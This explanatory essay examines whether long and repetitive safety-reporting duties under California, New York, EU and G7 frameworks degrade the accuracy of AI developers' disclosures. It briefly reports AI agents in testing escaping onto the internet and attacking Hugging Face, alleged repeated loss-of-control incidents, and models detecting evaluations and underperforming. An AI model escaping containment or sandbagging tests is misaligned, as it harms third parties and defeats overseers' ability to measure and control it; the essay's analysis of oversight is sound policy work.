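# Reporting burden and the accuracy of AI developers' safety disclosures

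## What AI developers report about safety, and what makes a report accurate

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, put safeguards on them, and report on both. The most familiar public report is the system card (or model card), which a developer publishes alongside a new model to describe its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Other reports go to government offices in confidence. Developers began much of this voluntarily, but California and the European Union now require a good part of it, and New York's requirements start on 1 January 2027. Outsiders depend heavily on these reports because the developer holds the model, the test data and the records. People disagree about how the growing number and length of the reports affect their accuracy.

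A single test result can pass through many of these documents. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff put 100 questions to the model about why virus experiments fail. The model answers 60 correctly, and the human virologists who sat the same test averaged 40. (The figures are fictional.)

The developer reports the assessment and its result in the system card. For a large company, this also meets California's requirement to publish a summary of both by the time of release. From January, the same text will meet New York's requirement too. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, receives a far longer account, which includes the tasks, the scoring, the comparison with human experts and a sample of the model's answers. The developer usually has to update this account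 six months after release. If the developer's own staff use the model, the score may well also appear in the summary of risks from internal use that the developer sends to California every three months and will soon send to New York. A developer that answers the G7's voluntary questionnaire also describes there how it tests for such risks.

### The reporting duties in late 2026

California's rules come from the State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025. They cover "frontier developers", meaning those who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties.

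A large developer must publish a safety framework, its policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. The framework covers ten topics, from the thresholds at which an ability becomes dangerous to the security of the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output). The developer reviews the framework at least once a year and publishes any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It also publishes a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes seven basic items, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large developer also summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the transparency report.

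Under SB 53, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers that make them are subject to civil penalties.

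"Catastrophic" here means that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. The legislature listed expert-level help with a biological weapon as one route to such harm, so the virology test clearly falls within the duty. But the legislature did not prescribe a test or a pass mark, and each developer sets its own thresholds. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

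New York has largely copied California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that its obligations were broad and lacked "adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that bring the act close to California's. The revenue threshold for large developers is now identical, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, matches California's law almost word for word on the ten framework topics and the contents of the transparency report.

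The differences are small, but they matter to whoever fills in the forms. In New York, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or having good reason to believe so. It may depart from the three-monthly schedule only if the state's new office within the Department of Financial Services agrees. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement on its ownership, addresses and contacts, and renew it every two years or when the information materially changes. The New York State Senate gave the office power to consider additional reporting requirements, so developers may have to report more in the future.

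The EU's AI Act covers more companies. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains that every provider of a general-purpose model must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, and that providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic" risks such as loss of human control. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, on the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

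Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, though they can also show this in other ways. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for a framework much like California's and a "Model Report" that has no American equivalent. The developer gives the AI Office the full Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer files an interim version. For its most capable models, the developer sends an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

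The code sets separate deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then report every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that.

Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories also keep a separate set of model documentation ready to give the AI Office on request. The Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

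The Hiroshima questionnaire, by contrast, has no legal force. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs it for the G7 and publishes what organisations submit. The questions follow the 11 actions in a G7 code of conduct, on matters such as risk assessment and incident reporting, and the first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD revised the form in May 2026 and invites yearly updates. When the new version launched, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (OECD, 2026).

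| What a large developer reports | California | New York (from January 2027) | EU code of practice | Hiroshima questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on severe risks | Public; yearly review | Public; yearly review | Full text to the AI Office; yearly assessment | Public description of practices |
| Risk-test results for a new model | Public summary at release | Public summary at release | Full report at release; six-monthly updates | Public description of how it assesses risk |
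| Risk from internal use | Confidential summary every three months | Confidential summary every three months | Part of the Model Report | No separate filing |
| Serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, then regular updates | Description of practices only |

The definitions differ, so the rows of the table overlap less neatly than they appear to. Suppose that thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt. Under the code, a signatory reports this to the AI Office within five days if the breach is serious. In California and New York, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer may not have to report it to either state. If someone dies, the deadlines are 72 hours in New York, ten days in the EU and 15 days in California. Either state can choose to accept an incident report that meets an equivalent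 federal standard, but neither has a provision for accepting the other state's. A developer therefore often answers several nearly identical questions and has to notice how they differ.

The duties to report on internal use are even vaguer. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what information about internal use a developer should give. Two companies could therefore meet the same duty with very different documents.

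### Four ways a report can fail

A report is false if it states something untrue, such as a score of 40 for a model that scored 60. Survey researchers call the gap between an answer and the true value measurement error, whether it comes from a mistake or a lie. An employee who copies from the wrong row and a manager who wants to hide a bad result can produce the same wrong number. Researchers can rarely tell from the number alone which happened, so the effect of burden is hard to measure.

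A report can also mislead when it accurately describes a poor test. A model may detect that it is being evaluated and perform below its real ability, which Samwald and colleagues include in their definition of deception. The developer would then report the score faithfully but give a wrong idea of what the model can do. Filling in the form more carefully would not help, though a better test might.

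A report is incomplete if it leaves out something the reader needs, even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a system card might give a model's virology score as 5 out of 100. That is correct for the version customers use, which refuses most questions about dangerous viruses, but the developer does not mention that the model scored 60 with the refusals switched off. A reader who sees only the 5 will probably conclude that the model knows little virology. In fact it knows more than the experts, and anyone who gets around the refusals can use that knowledge. The reader's mistake is understandable, because people generally assume that a report includes whatever matters. Selective reporting misleads in the same way. If a developer runs a test under ten different conditions and publishes only the three lowest scores, each score is accurate, but together they understate what the model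 can do.

The American laws require summaries, which leaves developers a good deal of room to omit information. A developer that redacts part of a public document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and must keep the full text for five years. But it does not have to say when it has left something out of a summary, so readers usually cannot tell that anything is missing.

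The EU code is stricter on this point. A signatory must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. It must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when the model is "fully elicited", meaning that testers have tried to bring out everything it can do. In the virology example, a developer would have to report both the 5 and the 60. The developer must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that it can't pick flattering ones.

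Other gaps come from when developers must report. Charnock and colleagues note that if developers report on internal use only when they release a model, uses not directly linked to that model, such as continuing AI research, may never appear in a report.

Reports also go out of date. The virology score was right in March, but the developer gave the model new tools in May, so by June the score understated what the model could do. California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer describes in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. The code has a longer list of triggers: further training, new tools, more computing power when the model runs, serious incidents, and advances in testing methods. Advances in testing matter because researchers can find a better way to draw out an unchanged model's abilities, which makes the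 old score misleading. Because the schedules differ, a developer's EU report can be current while its system card for the same model is out of date.

The remaining failure is that nobody can check the report. A verifiable claim is one that an outsider could check with the information released alongside it. "The model scored 60 percent on a virology test" is not verifiable if the developer releases no questions, scoring rules or sample answers. The claim may be true, but an outsider cannot tell. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a developer that understates the risks of its internal models when no external party can check. They see this as especially pressing for models that the public cannot use and so cannot test.

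Whether a claim can be checked depends on who is checking it. The AI Office receives the random samples and can demand more. Since August, the Commission can also evaluate models itself (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The public may get only a summary of the same Model Report. California's quarterly summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and SB 53 does not require developers to attach the underlying test data. Some of this secrecy is defensible. A developer should not publish a list of good questions about dangerous viruses with their answers, and both states allow redaction for reasons that include public safety.

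### Burden, length, redundancy and repetition

Reporting burden is the time, effort and irritation that a reporting duty causes the organisation that must report. Actual burden is the countable part, such as hours, pages, questions or forms. Perceived burden is how burdensome the people who fill in the forms say the duty is. Perceived burden can be low even when actual burden is high. For example, an engineer who spends three days on a risk assessment that seems worthwhile may complain less than a colleague who spends one afternoon retyping it into someone else's template.

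For a large developer that releases one frontier model early in 2027, follows the default schedules and has no incidents, the states would require more documents than the EU, but the EU would probably require more hours of work. Over the year the developer would send eight summaries of internal risk, four to each state. It would also publish one transparency report, give the AI Office a Model Report and one update, and perhaps revise its Hiroshima answers. That makes up to twelve documents, not counting the yearly review of its framework and New York's disclosure statement. But the eight summaries may be four texts sent twice, and the Model Report could easily take more work than all eight together.

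Firm figures on the hours that reporting takes are hard to find. Charnock and colleagues did not analyse the staff time their own proposed disclosures would require. They expect most of the work to be in the initial set-up, with each later report taking comparatively little time for developers that already produce model cards and evaluation results. That seems plausible for hours, but it doesn't address how carefully developers would write the later reports.

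People tend to use the word "burden" for three features of reporting duties that can vary independently. One is length, the number of questions or items in a form. The EU Model Report is long, covering the model's design and expected use, the case for releasing it, the risk analysis, every relevant evaluation, the safeguards, the security measures, outside reviews and the developer's plans for the next six months.

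Redundancy means that a developer has to report the same fact more than once on one form. The Model Report also has some redundancy. The developer includes the virology score in the evaluation results, then needs it again to support its estimate of the biological risk, and a third time to justify the decision that the risk is acceptable.

Repetition means that several bodies ask for the same fact, or that one body asks for it every quarter. The internal-use summaries are a clear example. Each may be only a few pages long and contain no repetition, but the developer still writes about much the same risks four times a year for two offices.

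Lawmakers have tried to limit the duplication in places. Both states accept a system card as the transparency report. Signatories to the EU code may refer to information they have already given the AI Office instead of repeating it, cover several closely connected models in one report, and reuse parts of an earlier risk assessment that still hold. These provisions save work, but they also allow developers to carry old statements into new reports without rechecking them, so an error in the first report can persist in later ones.

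People disagree about how much the reporting burden affects accuracy. Some think the burden itself causes errors, because people who face long or repeated forms get tired, hurry and reuse old answers. Others think incentives matter more, and that a developer will report badly when the truth would harm it and nobody is likely to check, however short the form. Still others think detail and repetition help expose errors, because outsiders can compare each additional statement with the rest.

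## The case that long and repetitive forms cause errors

Accurate answers take work, and the people who can do that work usually have other duties. As a form gets longer or is due more often, they give each answer less attention. On this view, reports become less accurate even when everyone involved is honest.

Some of the best support comes from ordinary business surveys. *Not Willing, Not Able* (Giesen and Hak, 2013) examined a compulsory Dutch survey of business finances. The form was typically more than 15 pages long and had 128 items on average, or as many as 504 for a large manufacturer. The respondents the researchers visited took a little over four hours on average to complete it, and the slowest took two and a half days. The researchers went through ten completed forms with the people who had filled them in and found that 23% of the items were wrong or wrongly left blank. Several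 respondents admitted that they had guessed very roughly, or even made deliberate errors, because finding the right figure would have taken too much work. They often assumed that one figure would make no difference to the national statistics.

Of the comments that businesses sent the Dutch statistics office about the survey in one year, 30% were explicit complaints about burden, and another 27% concerned questions that did not match the company's records. One respondent called the questions about steel and copper wire "idiotic" because the business kept no such records and needed days to gather the figures. Giesen and Hak concluded that people are more likely to make enough effort when a form requires less of it.

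Ten forms is a tiny sample, and one misreading could cause errors in several items on a form. Giesen and Hak also did not compare long forms with short ones, so it is unclear how many of the errors came from length. Many of their respondents considered accuracy a professional duty.

In AI policy, people have mostly objected to duplicate reporting because of its cost. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that government make reporting cheaper by "minimizing duplicative or redundant reporting". Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) supports a common format and more coherent rules across countries. The claim that burden also makes reports less accurate comes mainly from survey research.

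### Why people take shortcuts

The survey researcher Jon Krosnick offered the best-known explanation in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). When a good answer takes a lot of mental effort, some people give one just good enough to let them move on. Krosnick called this satisficing, a term he and Duane Alwin had borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon a few years earlier.

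Krosnick argued that shortcuts become more likely as the task gets harder and as the person's ability and motivation fall. As a formula:

chance of satisficing = (a₁ × task difficulty) ÷ (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The a's are weights. Nobody has exact numbers to put in, so the formula is more useful for comparing situations than for calculating a probability. It implies that the causes multiply, so if a form becomes twice as hard and the employee half as motivated, the pressure to take a shortcut quadruples. A burdensome form could easily have both effects, since obscure questions make the task harder and repetition makes people care less about it.

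Satisficing can be weak or strong. In weak satisficing, people go through every stage of answering (understanding the question, finding the information, forming a judgement and choosing a reply), but they do it carelessly. For example, an engineer filling in a safety form that asks "Do your safeguards withstand repeated attempts to get around them?" might remember one test that went well and tick "yes" without looking for the others. In strong satisficing, people skip at least one stage. A policy employee who has to rate twelve risks from 1 to 5 might give every one a 2 without opening the test results, and someone completing a quarterly report might paste in last quarter's answer without reading it.

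Researchers have found a good deal of evidence for the separate parts of the theory and less for the way Krosnick combined them. *Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 141 studies. Among the studies that examined each factor, 74% found that task difficulty significantly affected the quality of answers, 68% found this for motivation and 61% for ability. But only half of the 64 studies that could have tested whether these causes reinforce each other reported such an effect. Of 34 studies of unanswered questions, 18 found an effect that fitted the theory and 12 found one that contradicted it. Roberts and colleagues add that researchers seldom try to prove the theory wrong, and that those who find no effect tend to conclude that nobody was satisficing.

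People can also take shortcuts on purpose. In experiments with filter questions, some learn to answer "no" when a "yes" would bring more questions.

### How a company answers a form

Krosnick wrote about individuals answering questions about their own opinions. A company's answer is harder to produce because the knowledge is spread among many people. The OECD estimates that the Hiroshima questionnaire takes three to four hours, depending on "the availability of information and internal coordination". Its seven sections include risk evaluation, security, governance and research investment, so probably no single employee could answer them all.

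Willimack and Nichols, in *A Hybrid Response Process Model for Business Surveys* (2010), describe eight steps between a company's records and its finished answer. They worked at the US Census Bureau and drew on visits to 30 very large American companies in the late 1990s. To see how burden could cause an error at each step, suppose an AI company is preparing its quarterly summary of internal risk for California. The evaluation team ran the tests, the security team controls who can use the model, the lawyers check what the company releases, and a policy employee has to write the summary.

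The process starts when the company creates its records, long before the form arrives. Businesses mostly record what they need for management, regulators and accounting. Many of the companies that Willimack and Nichols visited could not say which county each of their sites was in, because their records did not include it. The AI company's engineers log test scores by training run, but the summary has to cover the version that staff now use. If nobody noted which run produced that version, the policy employee has to work it out. Every extra form with its own categories requires more of this work and creates more chances to match a score to the wrong model.

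The company also has to choose who will fill in the form. Willimack and Nichols found that reporting staff changed jobs often, and that managers sometimes gave a form to a newcomer as training. A company with many forms has more reason to do this because its experienced staff are busy. The AI company's policy employee joined in February and does not know that the evaluation team tested the model twice, once with its refusals on and once with them off.

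How carefully staff answer depends on what other work they have. The finance staff Willimack and Nichols met put requests from managers and investors first, then annual reports and filings with the tax and securities authorities. Government statistical surveys came fifth out of six. California's summary would probably rank higher than that because it is a legal duty, and the Hiroshima questionnaire lower because it is voluntary. But in the week of a model launch, staff have less time even for a legal filing, and the head of evaluations can spare the policy employee only ten minutes.

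The employee then has to understand the request. The corporate accountants tended to assume that an unclear question followed standard accounting definitions, and were usually right. AI developers have no comparable shared definitions. To the security team, an "incident" may be any break-in, which is much broader than California's definition. The University of Tokyo's EMA Lab interviewed 11 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, for *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), which lists ambiguities and misunderstandings in the Hiroshima questionnaire. An employee who answers several similar forms can easily apply one form's definition to another.

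Willimack and Nichols found that most of the burden came from retrieving the information, because it sat in different systems and with different people. Questions can change as they pass between those people. Bavdaž, in *Sources of Measurement Errors in Business Surveys* (2010), followed a quarterly trade survey through 28 Slovenian businesses. Some employees gave their colleagues the form and its instructions, others e-mailed a single question, and some passed on only their own interpretation. In the AI company, the policy employee is short of time and writes to an evaluator, "What did we get on virology?" The evaluator replies "5 out of 100", which is the customer version's score. The company's own researchers use the version that scored 60.

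Repetition causes another problem. All the companies that Willimack and Nichols visited used their previous answers as a guide when a survey was repeated. This kept the answers consistent, but it also preserved old mistakes, and people could miss changes in the questions. Companies that fill in the Hiroshima questionnaire again could have the same problems. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the revised form keeps the same sections but changes some of the questions in them.

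Next, the employee judges whether the information is good enough. When the large companies could not find a figure, they estimated it. Some, for example, divided their revenue among sites according to payroll, and did not necessarily tell the Census Bureau that they had done so. The AI company's policy employee wants to state how many people use the model without its refusals. The security team could count them from the access logs, but that would take a day, so the employee adds a few to last quarter's number.

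Even a correct answer can become misleading when an employee rounds it. The Census Bureau wanted percentages in whole numbers, and one company had so much revenue that a line of business it reported as 0% brought in a substantial sum. Similarly, if a model gives dangerous help in 4 out of 1,000 attempts, someone condensing forty pages of results into two might well write that 0.4% rate as "zero".

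Finally, someone senior reviews the answer and releases it. Reviewers in the large companies compared the figures with those already published, so that outsiders would get a consistent picture. This catches some mistakes but can also introduce them. The number of people with access to the model has risen since the AI company reported it in January, but the company's lawyer, who has an hour to check everything, assumes the new figure is a typing error and changes it back to the old one.

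The summary in this example is wrong in several places even though nobody lies. The example doesn't show how often this happens in real AI companies. Willimack and Nichols chose their companies by judgement rather than at random, and they asked mainly about numerical data, whereas safety reports are mostly prose. They left open whether their account fits other kinds of request. They also found that most reporting staff were conscientious and well trained.

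They found that burden depended much more on how easily a company could locate the information than on the length of the form, which complicates the case against long forms. A company with a good database may fill in forty pages more accurately than two pages about something nobody recorded.

### Why it matters how burdensome a form feels

Haraldsen, in *Identifying and Reducing Response Burdens in Internet Business Surveys* (2004), developed a model that explains why counting pages or hours is not enough. The causes of burden lie partly in the form, such as its length, wording and layout, and partly in the respondent's available time, interest and competence. Together they determine how burdensome the form feels, and that feeling affects the quality of the answers:

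design of the form + situation of the respondent → perceived burden → quality of the answers

Haraldsen, who worked at Norway's statistics office, weighs the burden against "gratifications", such as an interesting topic or useful feedback. A demanding form may therefore get good answers if people see the point of it. Haraldsen's model also separates the feeling of burden from its effects. If researchers measured burden by counting blank answers, they could not use the same blanks to show that burden makes people skip questions.

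In one Norwegian test, a respondent spent longer on the web version of a form than on the paper version but insisted that the web version was less of a burden, because it was more fun and there was no envelope to remember to post. Haraldsen also warns that saving time is not always an improvement, since people may finish sooner by skimming the questions. If Haraldsen is right, an AI company's staff are more likely to make errors when they reword an old risk analysis for another office than when they first write it.

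Jones, who worked at the UK's Office for National Statistics, described a typical shortcut in the 2012 lecture *Response Burden*. When a company's records do not match the question, people who find the form burdensome may just supply the closest figure they have. But Jones also called the research on burden and data quality inconclusive. *Response Burden and Data Quality in Business Surveys*, a later study that used the Bank of Italy's surveys, linked perceived effort to unanswered questions.

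Perceived burden also changes over time. Yan and Williams distinguish three kinds in *Response Burden* (2022), which mainly concerns household surveys. Initial burden is how demanding a survey looks when the request arrives, and it affects whether people take part. In one experiment, people who were told their survey was long found it more burdensome, whatever its actual length. Cumulative burden builds up as people answer, and can lead them to skip questions or settle for answers that are merely good enough. Continued burden affects people who are asked to take part in another round, and they may drop out if they remember the last one as unpleasant.

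All three could arise in AI reporting. A company might decline the Hiroshima questionnaire because it looks like too much work. Staff writing an EU Model Report might describe the evaluations at the beginning carefully and the security measures near the end carelessly. By the fourth quarterly summary, staff may be tired of the exercise.

However, a company cannot legally drop out of California's quarterly summaries. Companies may instead respond as businesses did to the compulsory trade survey that Bavdaž studied in Slovenia. More than 90% of businesses eventually responded, but a third of the forms needed some intervention, mostly because the data were incomplete or inconsistent. Some reluctant businesses gave in after repeated reminders and then took "the path of least resistance" by giving very rough estimates or skipping questions. A state can similarly ensure that a summary arrives every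 three months, but it will find it harder to make anyone rethink the contents each time.

### How copies go out of date

Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could base public reports about internal use on the confidential summaries they already write for the states, with the sensitive parts removed. But each time a company reuses a summary, it has another copy to keep up to date.

Suppose a company lets only 20 researchers use its model without refusals. It states this in its safety framework, its system card, its EU Model Report, its summaries for California and New York, and its Hiroshima answers. In May it extends access to 200 people, so someone has to correct all six documents. Suppose each correction has a 5% chance of being missed.

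Each of the six documents has a 95% chance of being up to date, so the chance that at least one is out of date is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. If the company kept the number in one place and all its reports referred to it, the chance of an out-of-date number would be 5%.

The 5% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that misses are independent. An employee working through a checklist of all six documents would probably either update them all or forget the whole job, so the chance of a miss would be closer to 5%. The example also assumes that every document is supposed to be current, but a system card describes a model at release, so an old number in it may still be correct for its date.

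Although the chance that at least one of the six documents is out of date is 26%, someone who reads only one of them has a 5% chance of finding an old number, the same as with a single source. If a single source is wrong, every reader gets the wrong number, whereas differences between six copies may alert somebody to the error. Repetition makes the average statement less accurate only if each copy gets less care as the number of copies grows, which Krosnick's theory gives a reason to expect. If having six copies raised the chance of missing each correction to 10%, any one document would be out of date twice as often, and the chance that at least one was out of date would rise to 47%.

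### Whether compliance staff solve the problem

Large AI companies can afford to employ people whose main job is reporting. These employees don't have to be tired or resentful, and they can keep a list of where each fact appears. Willimack and Nichols found that companies with a manager in charge of government reporting seemed to find the right people more easily. An AI company could also have its own models search its reports for contradictions.

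Defenders of the burden view can reply that compliance staff know only what others tell them. Suppose only three people understand how the virology test worked, and they must answer five questions for each of twelve reports a year. That makes 60 requests about one test, on top of their usual work. If they start answering from memory, the compliance staff may produce a neat, punctual report that is wrong. Software can find conflicting documents, but if the records don't show which is right, someone who knows what happened has to decide. The companies that Willimack and Nichols visited had professional reporting staff, most of them qualified accountants, and old errors were still carried over from one form to the next.

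Still, the company decides how many evaluators it employs, how well they document their tests and whether a launch takes priority over a report. Giesen and Hak met respondents who said they cared more about accurate answers than their managers did. A rich AI company could pay for more experts and better records. If it chooses not to, its errors come partly from the reporting burden and partly from how little it values accuracy.

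## The case that incentives matter more than form length

A developer that hires too few people to write its reports saves some salaries, but it could gain far more by leaving out a result that would delay a launch or frighten customers. On this view, developers report accurately when the truth does them little harm, and misstate or omit what would hurt them, regardless of the form's length.

### Reasons to withhold and reasons to disclose

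*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons a developer might withhold safety information. Rivals could learn from what it reports. News of incidents or weaknesses could damage its reputation and expose it to lawsuits. A developer may also hesitate to report if it doesn't know whether its competitors will take the same risks.

Launch dates add to the pressure. Suppose the virology result arrives two days before release, and the model scores 60 when its developer expected 35. Under its own safety framework, the developer may have to add safeguards before release, which could take a month. A manager who wants to launch on time has a motive to call the test unreliable, or to report only the model's score with its refusals on, which is 5.

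Kolt and colleagues also warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. For example, a developer that never tested its model with the refusals switched off would have no result of 60 to hide.

Developers have reasons to disclose too. Customers may prefer a company that is open about its problems, and if bad news will come out anyway, the company usually looks better by speaking first. Sometimes the news isn't bad for business, because a model that can do dangerous things can probably do useful ones as well. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the model was the company's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

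Both kinds of motive probably influenced developers' disclosures in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A state official later told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

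So companies do sometimes volunteer bad news. But Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from a lawsuit announced in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state has yet to prove these allegations, but if they are true, OpenAI was more forthcoming about an attack that its victim had noticed than about many of the other incidents.

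### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers would reveal even bad news about a product if buyers drew the right conclusion from silence. Suppose five developers test how often their models refuse dangerous requests and get scores of 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. Readers know that all five ran the test, but not which developer got which score. If no developer publishes its score, readers assume that each model refuses 60% of the time, the average.

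The developers that scored 100% and 80% look better if they publish, so they do. Readers now assume that the other three average 40%, which gives the 60% developer a reason to publish too. That lowers the average of the silent developers to 30%, so the 40% developer publishes, and everyone can work out that the last one scored 20%. Economists call this unravelling. If it always worked, the state would only have to stop companies from lying and would not have to require disclosure.

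Unravelling can stop early if publishing a detailed result can hurt the developer, for example by helping rivals or inviting lawsuits. Suppose a developer publishes only if doing so raises readers' estimate of its refusal rate by more than 25 percentage points. The 100% developer publishes. The remaining four average 50%, so the 80% developer publishes too. The remaining three average 40%, so the 60% developer would gain only 20 points and doesn't publish, which leaves readers unable to tell it from the developer that scored 20%.

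Readers may also not know which developers ran the test. Suppose publishing is free, but five more developers never tested their models, and readers take 60% as a fair guess for each of them. If the developers that scored 40% and 20% stay silent, readers can't tell them apart from these five. The seven silent developers average about 51%, so either of the two would look worse if it published.

Readers also have to notice that something is missing. A customer who has never heard of testing a model with its refusals off will not wonder how it scores, though a specialist may. Readers also need some reason to believe what developers publish, because if the 20% developer could safely claim 100%, nobody could learn anything from the claims.

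### SB 53's rule against false statements

SB 53 makes such lies riskier. It bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The word "misleading" matters because a developer can report the 5, leave out the 60 and still write nothing false.

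The California State Legislature made an exception for statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An employee who copies a score from the wrong row and never checks it may honestly believe it, but a court could still find the mistake unreasonable, even if the employee had a heavy workload.

A large developer that breaks the rule faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators responded to opponents by cutting the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million, adding the good-faith exception and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

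Suppose the state detects and fines one misstatement in ten. A developer that is considering a misstatement can then expect to pay, on average:

10% × (at most $1,000,000) = at most $100,000

If the misstatement is worth more than $100,000 to the developer, it is profitable unless reputational damage or other laws add to the cost. A company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold takes in $100,000 in less than two hours. Even if the state caught every lie, this fine alone could not deter one worth more than $1 million.

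The other costs may be much larger than the fine. Suppose a developer caught in a lie would also lose $50 million in business and other legal costs. The expected cost of lying is then 10% of $51 million, or $5.1 million. Doubling the fine would add only $100,000, whereas doubling the chance of detection would add $5.1 million. On these numbers, a state that wants honest reports should focus more on catching lies than on raising the fine.

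Nobody knows the chance of detection. The advocacy group ARI points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. ARI expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases. But the law protects employees who report violations if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and they are the people most likely to know about a missing result. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, is also building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

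The fine also depends on the number of violations, and the legislature did not define what counts as one. If a developer repeats a false claim in its system card, its safety framework and four quarterly summaries, a court might count six violations. Repetitive reporting would then make lying more expensive, raising the maximum fine to $6 million and the expected fine to up to $600,000.

SB 53 also leaves other laws in force. In the case against OpenAI, the attorney general cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and alleges that the company misled the public about how securely it tested its models. California may add more rules, since Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

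### Whether liability makes companies say less

A penalty for false statements might also discourage true ones. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that companies would now find it safer not to discuss catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts, especially if their views were unpopular.

The fine is probably too small to have much of this effect. If an honest blog post carries a 1% risk that a court will wrongly find it misleading, the expected fine is at most $10,000, which is unlikely to silence a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Other lawsuits may do more to make lawyers cautious. The attorney general is using OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards to argue that the company misled people, so a lawyer at another company might advise against making similar ones. Readers would lose little if companies stopped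 giving unsupported assurances, but they would lose more if lawyers also stopped engineers from writing frankly about safeguards that failed.

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion replied that the penalty does more good than harm if companies have to say enough about catastrophic risk anyway. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their risk assessments and the results. Failing to publish a compliant report carries the same maximum penalty as a false statement, so a developer can't escape the fine by leaving the section blank. The first commenter answered that nobody has to write a blog post or appear on a podcast, so companies still have an incentive to stay silent there. That seems right, but it is a smaller problem than silence in the official reports.

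Required fields limit omissions only if they are specific. If the form required the highest virology score under any test condition, the developer would have to report the 60, leave an obvious gap or lie. SB 53 requires only summaries, and ARI notes that a company could even comply by saying that it does essentially nothing to assess or reduce these risks.

### How a long form gives cover

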